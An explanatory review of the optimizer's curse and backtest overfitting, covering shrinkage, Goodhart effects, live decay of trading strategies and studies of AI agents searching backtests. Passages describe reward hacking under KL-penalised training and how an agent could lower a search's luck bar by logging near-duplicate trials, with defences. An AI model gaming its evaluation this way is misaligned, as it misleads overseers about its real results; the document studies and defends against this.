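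Bayesian shrinkage is one of several ways to correct a winner's estimate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared others on simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed a lot. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, did best when the options were similar.

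### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

A user who doesn't want to state a prior can subtract a multiple of the standard error from each score and pick the highest result. With a multiple of 1.645, which gives a one-sided 95% bound, the five-year strategy falls to 0.76 and the twenty-year strategy to 0.83, so the user picks the twenty-year strategy, as with shrinkage. With a multiple of 1, they fall to 1.05 and 0.98, and the user picks the five-year strategy. The order changes at a multiple of 1.34, and the method provides no basis for choosing the multiple.

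The bound can also overstate how well the winner of a search will perform. Requiring a 95% bound above zero is the same as testing each strategy at the 5% level, and at least one of 100 worthless strategies will almost always pass. The rule is useful for comparing records of different lengths, but the user still has to correct for the number of trials.

### Noisier candidates and weaker sources

A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the harm from unequal noise with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label read 60, so a person who trusted the labels would have chosen a box with five fewer coins than the best one. At least one noisy label exceeds 50 about 94% of the time.

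Instructions to agents can create the same problem. If the user asks for a Sharpe ratio above 1.5 without fixing the length of the record, a worthless strategy has a 6.7% chance of passing on one year of data and a 0.04% chance on five. The strategies that pass will mostly have short records. *The optimizer's curse and wrong way reductions* cites work by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu on this pattern, in which top performers aren't the most impressive because extreme performance indicates unreliability.

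Candidates can also come from sources of different quality. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares five ways of generating data transformations for training image classifiers. A quick score after one pass through the training data stood in for the result after twenty. On one data set, the quick scores and final results were strongly correlated (0.76) and ranked the five methods almost identically. On another, where the correlation was −0.02, brute-force search had the highest average quick score and the lowest average final result. The paper attributes this to picking the highest of thousands of noisy scores. That explains the high quick scores but not the last place, because choosing by an uninformative score should amount to choosing at random. The brute-force candidates were probably also weaker on average.

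### A default that was worth keeping

The user usually has an alternative that the agent didn't propose, such as an index fund. The US stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio of 0.64 is based on about a century of data, so the same prior shrinks it only to 0.58, while the five-year strategy's backtest of 1.5 shrinks to 0.47. If she moves all her money from the fund to the strategy, her expected Sharpe ratio falls, even though the strategy's backtest beats the fund's 0.98 for 2017–2021. A five-year strategy would need a backtest Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 for its estimate to match the fund's.

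Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a general threshold for giving up a default. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the spread of the true effects and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. With independent errors, a change is worth adopting only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²

If the average proposal lowers performance by two points and the error is twice the spread, the threshold is eight points. The common rule of keeping whatever scores higher sets the threshold at zero, which is right only when the average proposal is neutral.

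In one set of experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. After the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. In a question-sorting task, one model started from an already good instruction and judged its rewrites on 16 questions. Its score on those questions rose by 12.5 points, but its accuracy on 600 unused questions fell by 2.2 points.

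Actual losses like this one were small and uncertain. In a preregistered test on a different task, the loops finished 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, with a standard error of 0.7, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. Hu and Tang have much stronger evidence that the loops' scores overstated progress than that the loops reduced accuracy.

Stricter rules didn't reliably fix the problem either. One such rule was a fixed 5% significance test, which resembles requiring the lower confidence bound on the gain to be above zero. On the question-sorting task, it scored 7.4 points lower than keeping every apparent improvement with a small model, and 12.3 points lower with a larger one. The starting instruction was poor, and most first rewrites really improved it. A threshold calibrated on pilot runs finished 2.1 points behind, with a standard error of 1.1. The formula gives the best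 decision for one step on fresh questions, but the loops reused the same questions at every step.

### Betting on the inflated score

Even if the strategy is the right pick, the user can lose money by betting too much on it. The Kelly rule is a standard formula for the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest. It sets a portfolio's annual volatility equal to the strategy's Sharpe ratio. If S is the true ratio and k is the volatility she chooses, her long-run growth above the risk-free rate is about

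k × S − k² / 2 per year

If she trusts the score, she sets k at 1.5. With a true ratio of 0.47, her growth rate is about −0.43, and her wealth typically shrinks by about a third each year relative to government notes. Growth turns negative once k is more than twice S, and 1.5 is more than three times 0.47. If she used the shrunken estimate for k instead, her wealth would grow by about 11% a year. Many traders bet only half the Kelly amount, which here would give her growth of only about 7%.

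### Errors with heavy tails

So far, among candidates with equal noise, a higher score has always meant a higher estimate of true value. This can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and examines what happens to V as someone pushes U higher.

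They mainly study language models trained on human feedback. Training rewards the model for scoring well on a learned reward function and penalizes it for straying far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty is meant to limit the harm from errors in the reward function, but it fails to do so if those errors have heavy tails. A model can produce outputs with rewards above some high level t with probability c/t, and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average reward by about c. As t grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, because extreme rewards were not very rare under the original model. Since c can be any size, the average reward can rise without limit while the true value stays no better than the original model's.

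Another of their results is closer to our user's instruction. Suppose an agent accepts any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, the threshold keeps rising, and X is independent of V. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates. If X has a tail thinner than any exponential and V has no upper bound, the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

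The luck in a Sharpe ratio is close to normally distributed when the returns are, so it belongs to the harmless case. Errors in the backtest are more dangerous. Suppose one five-year trial in a hundred has a data fault that adds an error with a standard deviation of 5, and τ is still 0.3. A score of 1.5 then implies a true ratio of about 0.44, a score of 2.0 implies 0.32 and a score of 2.5 implies 0.03. Above a certain point, a better score is mainly evidence of a fault. This mixture isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it behaves as if it were over the range of scores a user would see.

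Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tail is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true values follow a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for the rest. Neither the true values nor the errors have heavy tails, but the average true value of the accepted candidates still goes to zero as the threshold rises, because almost all the very high scores belong to mediocre candidates with large errors.

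Capping extreme scores can remove the heavy tail, but it can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed. If its developer caps the rewards, the agent has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so they don't blame heavy tails for earlier findings that optimising too much against such models makes the outputs worse. They suspect instead that the errors depend on the true value.

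### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes three kinds of Goodhart effect besides the regressional kind, which comes from noise in the measure. The extremal kind occurs when selection reaches a range where the measure relates differently to the goal. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle. The causal kind comes from acting on the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. The adversarial kind occurs when someone with other aims exploits the measure.

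The optimizer's curse is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant say this form "cannot be avoided", and *Embedded Agency* advises readers to "just use Bayes". Both are right, despite seeming to conflict, because shrinkage can predict the gap between score and value but can't close it.

The threshold result of Kwa and colleagues is also regressional, because it uses the same model of goal plus independent noise. Selection still helps with the normal noise in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple version, but extreme selection stops helping when the noise is heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls this the weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, as opposed to the strong form, in which it does harm. Even the weak form hurts a user who gave up a good index fund for the average candidate. Faulty backtests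 are closer to the extremal kind, since the highest scores come from a different process than the ordinary ones.

### How agents divide their measurements

An agent that can repeat a measurement can reduce the noise before it chooses. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tests how well language models do this. Its simulated laboratory has 160,000 candidates, each with a hidden true value, and only the top 7% work at all. An agent gets 60 measurements in 15 rounds of four, and can use each to measure a new candidate or remeasure an old one. A reading is the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value, and about 15% of measurements fail. At the end, the agent nominates one candidate.

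Karim and Keon split the nominee's shortfall from the best possible value, 8.76, into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best possible candidate and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it nominated. These are the results on a computer-generated set of candidates, next to those of a simple scripted rule that tries small changes to its current best and re-tests that best once a round:

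| Agent | Measurements spent on re-tests | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 |

All five models nominated worse candidates than the scripted rule. Three of them measured too few candidates, though they chose almost perfectly among those. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about as widely as the rule but then often nominated a candidate because of a lucky reading. In 78% of its runs, it had measured its nominee only once. Karim and Keon replayed those runs with the last round spent on re-testing the three leaders, which recovered only about a quarter of the selection loss. By then, dozens of candidates had a single reading, and four measurements were too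 few to check them all.

The original prompts for each round didn't include the fact that the final score would be the nominee's true value. Karim and Keon added a sentence saying so, corrected a mistake in the stated number of measurements, and reran the three models that re-tested most, each under two versions of the prompt. In five of the six comparisons, the share of re-tests changed by less than 1.1 percentage points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share fell from 94.4% to 89.8%. Its nominees didn't improve, and under the other version of the prompt they got worse by 0.16. When asking for a nominee, Karim and Keon had always asked for the one with the highest true value, so the models may have known the goal already.

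Giving the models the explicit rule for choosing a nominee seemed to help one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, by 0.07. This was the only one of six planned comparisons that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On 120 new runs, the gain was 0.008, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Giving the models a list of ten untried candidates worked better, cutting re-tests by 18 to 31 percentage points in the three that re-tested most. On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had measured fewer than four different candidates per run on average. With the list, the true value of the candidates they nominated rose by more than three units.

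How much re-testing is worthwhile depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences between candidates. In the generated set, the ten best candidates differ by at most a third of the noise's standard deviation, and the scripted rule did best with one re-test per round. On two real proteins, the best candidates are much further apart, and the rule did best with no re-tests.

An agent that searches old prices can't make this trade-off. Scoring the same strategy again on the same five years gives the same number, including the same luck, so a second measurement has to come from data that the search hasn't used.

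## How much of a selected backtest survives in live trading?

A strategy's results from after it was chosen could not have influenced the choice. Researchers have collected such results for amateur trading algorithms, products sold by investment banks and patterns published in academic journals. Performance usually fell, but by very different amounts, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Amateur algorithms on Quantopian

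Quantopian was a website where anyone could write and backtest a trading algorithm, and the company planned to invest in the best ones. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later results. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

Even backtests free of overfitting would have predicted six-month results little better, so that finding does not prove overfitting. The standard error of a six-month Sharpe ratio is 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier shrinkage example, the true ratios themselves would have explained only about 4% of the variation in six-month results. Five-year backtests of algorithms picked at random would have explained about 1.3%.

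The more often a user had backtested an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest, which is a better sign of overfitting. Volatility, the largest past loss and the use of hedging all predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation among algorithms outside its training set. However, if those algorithms traded in the same months as the ones in the training set, the model may only have learned which style suited those months.

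In the forum thread about the paper, the winner of Quantopian's first contest explained how he had overfitted his entry. He searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks of the backtest period, bought those, and tuned one parameter to make the largest loss look small. The algorithm did very well in the one-month contest and then performed badly. He suggested that the company choose algorithms by live results instead of backtests, but with only six months of live data, the best of 888 worthless algorithms would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 4.5.

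### Strategies sold by banks

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies to large investors, often using a backtest as evidence. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 such strategies from 15 banks in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). Alternative beta strategies follow fixed rules to earn returns from well-known sources, such as buying cheap shares or recent winners.

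LeCompte summarises the results in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and the median fall was 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio. A 73% fall would reduce our user's 1.5 to 0.41, close to the 0.47 that shrinkage gave.

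Selection alone could explain a fall of this size. The standard error of the ratio over 10.7 years is 0.31. If a bank tried about 300 independent strategies, each with a true ratio of 0.31, the best would score about 1.20 on average. The 65 negative ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because even if all 215 strategies had a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 would have had a negative ratio over 4.6 years by chance.

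The 2008 financial crisis might also have lowered the live results, so Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez repeated the comparison with only three years on each side of the launch. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), a blog post by developers of the deflated Sharpe ratio, reports that the median fall was still 62%. Contrary to the post's claim that the shorter window avoids the crisis, the first three live years included part of it for most of the 96 strategies launched between 2005 and 2009.

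The most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This is consistent with overfitting, since every extra rule or parameter gives the designer more versions to try. LeCompte cautions that markets may also have adapted to the strategies. In four families of strategies, alpha (the return beyond a benchmark) fell by about half but remained statistically significant in three.

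### Patterns from academic journals

McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies. For each one they bought the fifth of stocks that the original study expected to do best and bet against the fifth it expected to do worst. They compared returns over three periods:

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
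| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.58% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from the falls in the raw averages.

Even the larger fall is smaller than the 73% for the banks' strategies, although the first is a fall in returns and the second a fall in Sharpe ratios. Backtest length probably explains some of the difference. The academic samples averaged 27 years, and with the same search, luck raises the Sharpe ratio only about 60% as much over 27 years as over the banks' 10.7 years.

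### Overfitting, competition or a changed market?

McLean and Pontiff chose the three periods to separate overfitting from competition. Luck in the original sample should disappear as soon as the sample ends, whereas most investors can't trade on a finding until they have read about it. The 26% fall before publication is an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, because some investors will have seen early drafts. The remaining 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of publication. Trading data support this account, since trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication, as did bets against the stocks that the predictor ranked lowest. Returns also fell further for predictors that were cheap to trade on.

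Later evidence makes the role of publication less certain. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, such as the change in assets divided by last year's sales. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected every ratio with a t-ratio above 2 in the same sample period, then tracked the returns of both the predictor and the selected ratios after that period. The published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the selected ratios kept 51%. If readers of academic journals had caused most of the decline, the selected ratios should have held up better. Dropping ratios whose returns were more than 10% correlated with those of the matching published predictor made little difference. Investors may have found the same patterns without reading the papers, so competition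 could still explain much of the decline.

Another test by Chen and colleagues suggests that the market changed. They took the 20 accounting items that best predicted returns in 1963–1980, before journals had published most of the related findings. The average return from trading on these items did not fall in 1981–2004, but after 2004 it was only about 40% of its original level. Overfitting would have lowered returns from 1981. They mention the spread of the internet and learning from academic papers as possible causes of the later decline.

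One group of researchers rebuilt 60 published strategies, whose Sharpe ratios fell by about half after publication, and tested whether signs of overfitting or ease of trading predicted the size of the fall. Publication year alone explained 30% of the variation, with later discoveries decaying more. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or results that depended on a few observations, explained another 15%, and ease of trading added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the evidence favours overfitting over copying by investors. But publication year, the best predictor, fits either explanation, because recent authors may have searched harder for something new and investors may have copied recent strategies faster.

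In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), Chang Liu examines whether institutions launch strategies just after conditions have suited them. The data cover 1,726 strategies from ten institutions over 2009–2025 and come from Liu's employer, an asset manager. With all strategies scaled to a volatility of 10%, the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch (a Sharpe ratio of 0.41) to 1.0% in the year after (0.10).

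Liu then sorted the strategies by how well others of the same type had done in the year before launch, relative to their long-run average. Returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points after launch in the fifth of strategies whose peers had done worst, and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two fifths whose peers had done best. Overfitting alone wouldn't explain the rise, because it inflates backtests in good and bad markets alike.

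The paper's central estimate is less convincing. Each extra percentage point of return in the year before launch was associated with an extra 0.137 points in the year after. This fell to 0.034 when Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies, and to 0.025 relative to market indices. Liu concludes that backtests mostly reflect the market conditions before launch. However, only the live returns behind the 0.137 are scaled to 10% volatility. For a strategy with 5% volatility, this difference alone would halve the estimate. The 0.137 also hardly changed when Liu added the benchmark's return to the original regression as a control, which would be surprising if market conditions explained most of it.

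Favourable timing doesn't explain the average fall well either. Liu found that returns in the six months before each launch were slightly lower on average than those at random points in the preceding three years, so the typical launch didn't follow an unusually good spell for that strategy. Average returns then dropped sharply around the launch date, as they would if the whole backtest had been inflated. Conditions before launch seem to help predict which strategies will fall furthest, but overfitting remains a likely reason for the average fall.

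Liu suggests lowering the expected return by 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which conditions at launch were better than usual. This adjustment looks too large. Returns differed by about 5 points between Liu's best and worst fifths. In a normal distribution, the averages of those fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, which implies an adjustment of roughly 2 points per standard deviation.

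### Are most published findings false?

Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu, who proposed the hurdle of a t-statistic above 3, concluded in 2016 that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang later retested 452 published patterns in stock returns, giving very small companies less weight than many of the original studies had. Only 35% passed an ordinary 5% significance test.

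Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) disagree in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, concluding that most factors replicate and also work in a new data set covering 93 countries. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* gives their replication rate as 82%. LeCompte's *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability* reports a rate of 84.9% across 153 factors in a 2021 draft of the paper, and notes that the returns don't account for trading costs.

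The two sides treat multiple testing differently. A Bonferroni correction becomes stricter with every factor anyone tests. Jensen and colleagues use a Bayesian model that estimates all the factors together and shrinks their returns, much as Smith and Winkler recommend for any set of noisy estimates. The factors fall into 13 themes, and if several related factors have made money, the model treats that as evidence for each of them, so testing a large number of factors strengthens the evidence for them.

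The two studies also count success differently. Hou, Xue and Zhang tested whether a factor's average return differed from zero. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, Jensen and colleagues measured success relative to the capital asset pricing model, which means they first removed the return due to general market exposure. A factor that tends to lose money when the market rises can fail the first test and pass the second.

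Alpha Architect's *Is there a replication crisis in finance* describes two criticisms of finance research. The first is that other researchers can't reproduce the results on the same data, or can only do so with exactly the same method. The second is that the results are real patterns in the old data but were found by testing many hypotheses, so they won't hold in other data.

Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann rebuilt 212 published predictors and got t-ratios that generally matched those in the original papers. This answers much of the charge that the published results can't be reproduced. In earlier work, they estimated that correcting for selection by researchers and journals lowers average returns by only about 12%.

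The returns that McLean and Pontiff measured also make it unlikely that most of these predictors were false. A false predictor should earn nothing on average after its original sample ends, but between then and publication the average predictor still earned about 74% of its in-sample return. If the false predictors had looked as profitable as the others in the original samples, they could make up at most about 26% of all the predictors.

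The sceptics' concern about small companies still matters to an investor. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues chose accounting ratios each June by their returns over the previous 30 years. For the ratios with the most negative returns, which an investor could profit from by reversing the bets, the return shrank the next year by only 17% when every company had equal weight, but by 57% when larger companies had more weight. Part of that difference is luck, because the size-weighted strategies had average t-ratios of only about 2, compared with about 4 for the others. But an effect that is strongest in small companies is expensive to trade and may leave little profit after costs.

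### Does it help to have a theory?

A common defence against overfitting is to accept only strategies with an economic explanation. The finance professor John Cochrane wrote in his textbook that the best hope for finding factors that last is to understand the economic risks behind them. A return that investors earn for bearing a risk they dislike should persist even after everyone knows about it.

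Chen and colleagues tested this by sorting 199 published predictors by how the original papers explained them. The papers attributed 18% of the predictors to risk and 59% to mistakes by investors, and took no clear position on the rest. The table compares the performance of these groups with that of two sets of strategies the researchers found by data mining.

| How the strategies were found | Share of original return kept |
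| --- | --- |
| Published predictors, all | 53% |
| Published, explained by risk | 29% |
| Published, not explained by risk | 58% |
| Accounting ratios with t above 2 | 51% |
| Ticker-letter portfolios with t above 2 | About 0% |

The figures for predictors with and without a risk explanation come from a regression that weights the data differently, so they don't average to 53%. The gap between the two figures is only marginally significant, because just 36 predictors had a risk explanation. But the data are clearly inconsistent with the idea that such an explanation prevents decay.

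Backing a predictor with a mathematical model didn't help either. Only 25 of the 199 predictors had one, and those with the most rigorous models did worst after their samples ended. One paper predicted stock returns from companies' real estate holdings, using a detailed model matched to many features of the US economy. From the end of its sample in 2005 through 2022, the predictor earned 0.01% a month. These results don't suggest that a more rigorous model helps a predictor last, though with so few cases they are only weak evidence that it hurts.

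Even the value premium, a famous predictor with plenty of theory behind it, did no better than predictors found by data mining. Between 1963 and 1990, shares that were cheap relative to the company's book value beat expensive ones by 0.96% a month. Chen and colleagues found 171 accounting ratios with similar returns and t-ratios over the same years. From 1991, the value premium was 0.62% a month, while the 171 ratios averaged 0.69%. Momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, did somewhat better than its data-mined counterparts.

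The choice of data mattered much more. The ticker-letter portfolios chose companies by the letters in their symbols, like the earlier example with S and U. There were only 3,160 of them, about a tenth as many as the accounting ratios, but none of their apparent predictive power survived. The number of strategies with a t-ratio beyond 2 in either direction helps to explain why the accounting ratios did better. If all 29,000 accounting ratios had been worthless, about 1,300 would have passed that threshold. In a typical sample period about 6,000 did, so luck can account for less than a quarter of them.

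Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the amount of data mining is irrelevant, because in their model the expected decay depends on how informative the candidates are, not on how many there are. Bayesian shrinkage doesn't depend on the number of trials either. But a larger search usually ends with a higher score, and more of that score is luck. Their 51% is also an average over thousands of strategies, but our user will get only the one with the highest score.

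Asking the agent to explain why its winning strategy works would probably give her little protection. Chen and colleagues suggest that a talented theorist can justify nearly any pattern, and an agent can write its explanation after it has seen the backtest. Restricting the search beforehand to data with a plausible connection to company value looks more useful. That restriction also relies on a theory, though a much simpler one than most in the journals. The evidence covers papers published between 1973 and 2016, and a theory that someone wrote down before looking at the data might do better.

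### Short records and missing strategies

The live records are long enough to estimate the average fall in performance, but not to judge most individual strategies. At the median live Sharpe ratio of 0.31 in the banks' data, a strategy would need about 28 years of live trading for its record to be significantly above zero in a one-sided 5% test. Liu also trained a model on earlier launches to predict which strategies would have a negative return in their first live year. For strategies meant to earn steady returns, its predictions on later launches were slightly worse than chance.

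All the samples leave strategies out. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez started with a database of about 3,000 and kept only 215 unique strategies with enough data. If banks quickly withdrew products that did badly, the true fall may be larger than 73%. Liu argues that the estimated fall is a lower limit because the sample lacks every strategy that the institutions considered but never launched. But including those strategies could make the average fall smaller, because institutions would tend to reject candidates with poor backtests, which had benefited less from luck. Liu's returns also exclude trading costs, so investors would have received less.

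Missing trial counts are a more serious gap. Wiecki and colleagues could count how often users had run each backtest, but no such counts exist for the banks' strategies or the published predictors. Without them, nobody can calculate a proper deflated Sharpe ratio for each strategy and check whether the strategies that passed did better after launch than those that failed.

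## What do AI agents find when they search backtests?

Software can log every backtest an agent runs, whereas nobody knows how many strategies the banks tried before launching one. A researcher can use the log to compute a deflated Sharpe ratio from the actual number of trials, then test the winning strategy on years the agent never saw. Eray Gençay, an independent researcher in Germany, did this in two studies published in August and November 2026.

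### The best of 102 trials

In the August study, Gençay's *What survives honest evaluation?*, GPT-4.1 (a model OpenAI released in April 2025) proposed 100 strategies for trading shares in large US companies. The agent could use daily prices and volumes for 453 companies, but each strategy could trade only the 200 with the highest recent volume. The backtests included costs for commissions, spreads, the effect of large orders on prices, and borrowing shares to bet against them. The agent saw results for 2017–2021, and Gençay kept 2022–2025 as a holdout. Ninety-nine of the proposals were usable, and the ledger held 102 trials, including reference strategies.

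| Strategy | Sharpe ratio 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio 2022–2025 | Total return 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's best, from a separate search | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Equal holdings of all the stocks | 1.15 | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| S&P 500 index fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 51.5% |
| Random weights | 0.06 | −0.09 | −1.0% |

GPT-4.1's winning strategy re-ranked stocks monthly by recent price moves and unusual volume, and bet that the moves would reverse. For 102 trials with this spread of scores, the luck benchmark was 1.21. That gave the strategy a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the required 0.95, so it failed on the 2017–2021 data alone.

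This rejection depended heavily on the choice of formula. With near-normal returns, the same strategy passes a Bonferroni correction for 102 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.008. The 2026 revision of the deflated Sharpe ratio would give it a score of about 0.99 if the trials were independent. A user who relied on either method would have accepted a strategy that then earned almost nothing for four years.

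The holdout doesn't prove that the strategy was worthless, either. Gençay's 95% interval for 2022–2025 runs from −0.80 to 1.14, which excludes 1.69 but includes the index fund's 0.67. Shrinking 1.69 with the prior from the earlier example gives an estimate of about 0.5 for the true ratio, and the observed 0.18 is well within a four-year record's margin of error of that estimate.

Gençay also ran a shorter search five times, with 18 trials each. All five winners came from the same family of strategies, which trade when volatility breaks out of its usual range. The system rejected them because their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29, yet all five made money in the holdout, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. The strategy that collapsed had a much higher deflated Sharpe ratio than any of them. This is weak evidence against the test, since three of the five winners were nearly identical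 and holding the stocks did about as well in those years.

Profit in a holdout is weak evidence too. In a second set of tests, on 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, a portfolio with random weights earned 23% over the nine holdout years.

### A leak and a collapse that the tests missed

Gençay's deliberately leaky signal had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, and its Sharpe ratio was higher in the holdout (51.5) than in 2017–2021 (34.7). Corrections for luck test whether a score is too high for chance to explain, and this score was. The holdout didn't expose the leak because it was present in both periods.

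Gençay makes it impossible for the agent to build a signal that uses future data. The agent assembles strategies from a fixed list of features instead of writing code. None of these features uses future data, and the backtest trades one day after each signal. An instruction to avoid future data would be weaker, because an agent can break it by mistake.

Accidental leaks can be less obvious than a Sharpe ratio of 35. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026), four models wrote code that ranks Chinese stocks each morning. In one run, the model applied a filter meant for the previous day's data to the same day's data, so all 210 of its candidates used closing prices that were not yet known at the time of the trade. Ten of them would have qualified for the final selection if an automatic check of the source code had not caught the error.

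The probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01 for GPT-4.1's search, even though the winner later collapsed. This probability measures only relative performance, and the winner kept outranking the other candidates, most of which lost money, in every part of 2017–2021. The calculation also used no data from after 2021, so it couldn't detect a later change in the market.

The same measure was 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 5's search and 0.80 for an agent's search over the 39 funds. The winner of the fund search fell from 0.37 to −0.23. All three winners did badly, so a low value of this measure did not mean that the winner would do well.

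A small trial count didn't guarantee success either. Gençay took a set of weekly trading rules he had used himself and tested them on gold. They earned 34% in 2007–2016 and lost 13% in 2017–2025, while gold returned 257%. The ledger counted the rules as one trial, excluding any versions he tried while developing them.

### Putting the correction inside the search

A correction applied after the search can reject a winner only once the agent has used its whole budget. In the November study, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay made the luck benchmark, √V × K(N), part of the search. After every trial, the software recalculates the benchmark from the variance V and number N of the trials so far. A new candidate replaces the agent's current best strategy only if it beats both that strategy and the benchmark. Because later trials can raise the benchmark, the software rechecks the final strategy.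 If that strategy fails, the software reports "no certifiable discovery".

This rule creates a weakness. Suppose the agent adds a mediocre strategy, perhaps a slightly altered copy of an earlier one, whose score equals the average of the ledger. The count rises, which raises K(N), but the scores are now less spread out, which lowers √V. Gençay works out both effects, using the approximation K(N) ≈ √(2 ln N):

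- The sum of squared deviations stays the same while its divisor grows from N − 1 to N. V shrinks by the factor (N − 1)/N, so √V falls by about 1/(2N).
- K(N) rises by about 1/(2N ln N).

Adding a trial with an average score lowers √V by a larger percentage than it raises K(N) whenever ln N exceeds 1, so from the third trial on. At 30 trials, √V falls by 1.7% and K(N) rises by only 0.5%. If 30 independent trials have a variance of 0.20, the amount expected from luck over five years, the bar is 0.93. Thirty more trials at the average would lower it to 0.74, and an unchanged strategy that scored 0.8 would then pass.

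Gençay calls this variance dilution. Any candidate that scores within roughly one standard deviation of the mean tends to lower the bar. In an ordinary search, occasional extreme scores offset this, but an agent that produces many variations on a mediocre idea gets few extreme scores.

One defence is a variance floor, a minimum value for V that the user sets in advance. Gençay set it at 0.12, based on ledgers from his earlier searches. With 100 trials, this keeps the bar at about 0.88 or higher. Dilution can still lower the bar somewhat, because it would normally be 1.13 for 100 independent worthless trials.

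The other defence is to keep the bar at the highest value it has reached, so that an agent can't lower it by logging needless trials. However, an early burst of widely scattered scores can then leave the bar too high for the rest of the search. An agent that already has a passing strategy also has a reason to stop exploring, since an unusual new candidate might raise the bar and disqualify that strategy.

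Gençay decided not to use the effective number of trials in the formula for the bar, because the agent could then lower both that number and V by running near-copies.

He tested the defences by replaying twelve recorded searches and inserting 30 near-average, near-duplicate trials after the thirtieth trial in each. The unprotected bar fell by a median of 0.18, close to the 0.19 in the example above. The bar with the floor fell by 0.05, and the bar that wasn't allowed to fall stayed the same. After the insertion, strategies passed the unprotected bar in four of the twelve searches, compared with one search under each defence.

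### What the searches reported

Gençay ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same stocks and funds as before. He fixed the parameters and comparisons in advance, except for a small extra test with company accounts. In 37 searches the agent had to clear the bar, and in 36 of those it reported no certifiable discovery. In the other 16 there was no bar, and the agent reported a strategy each time.

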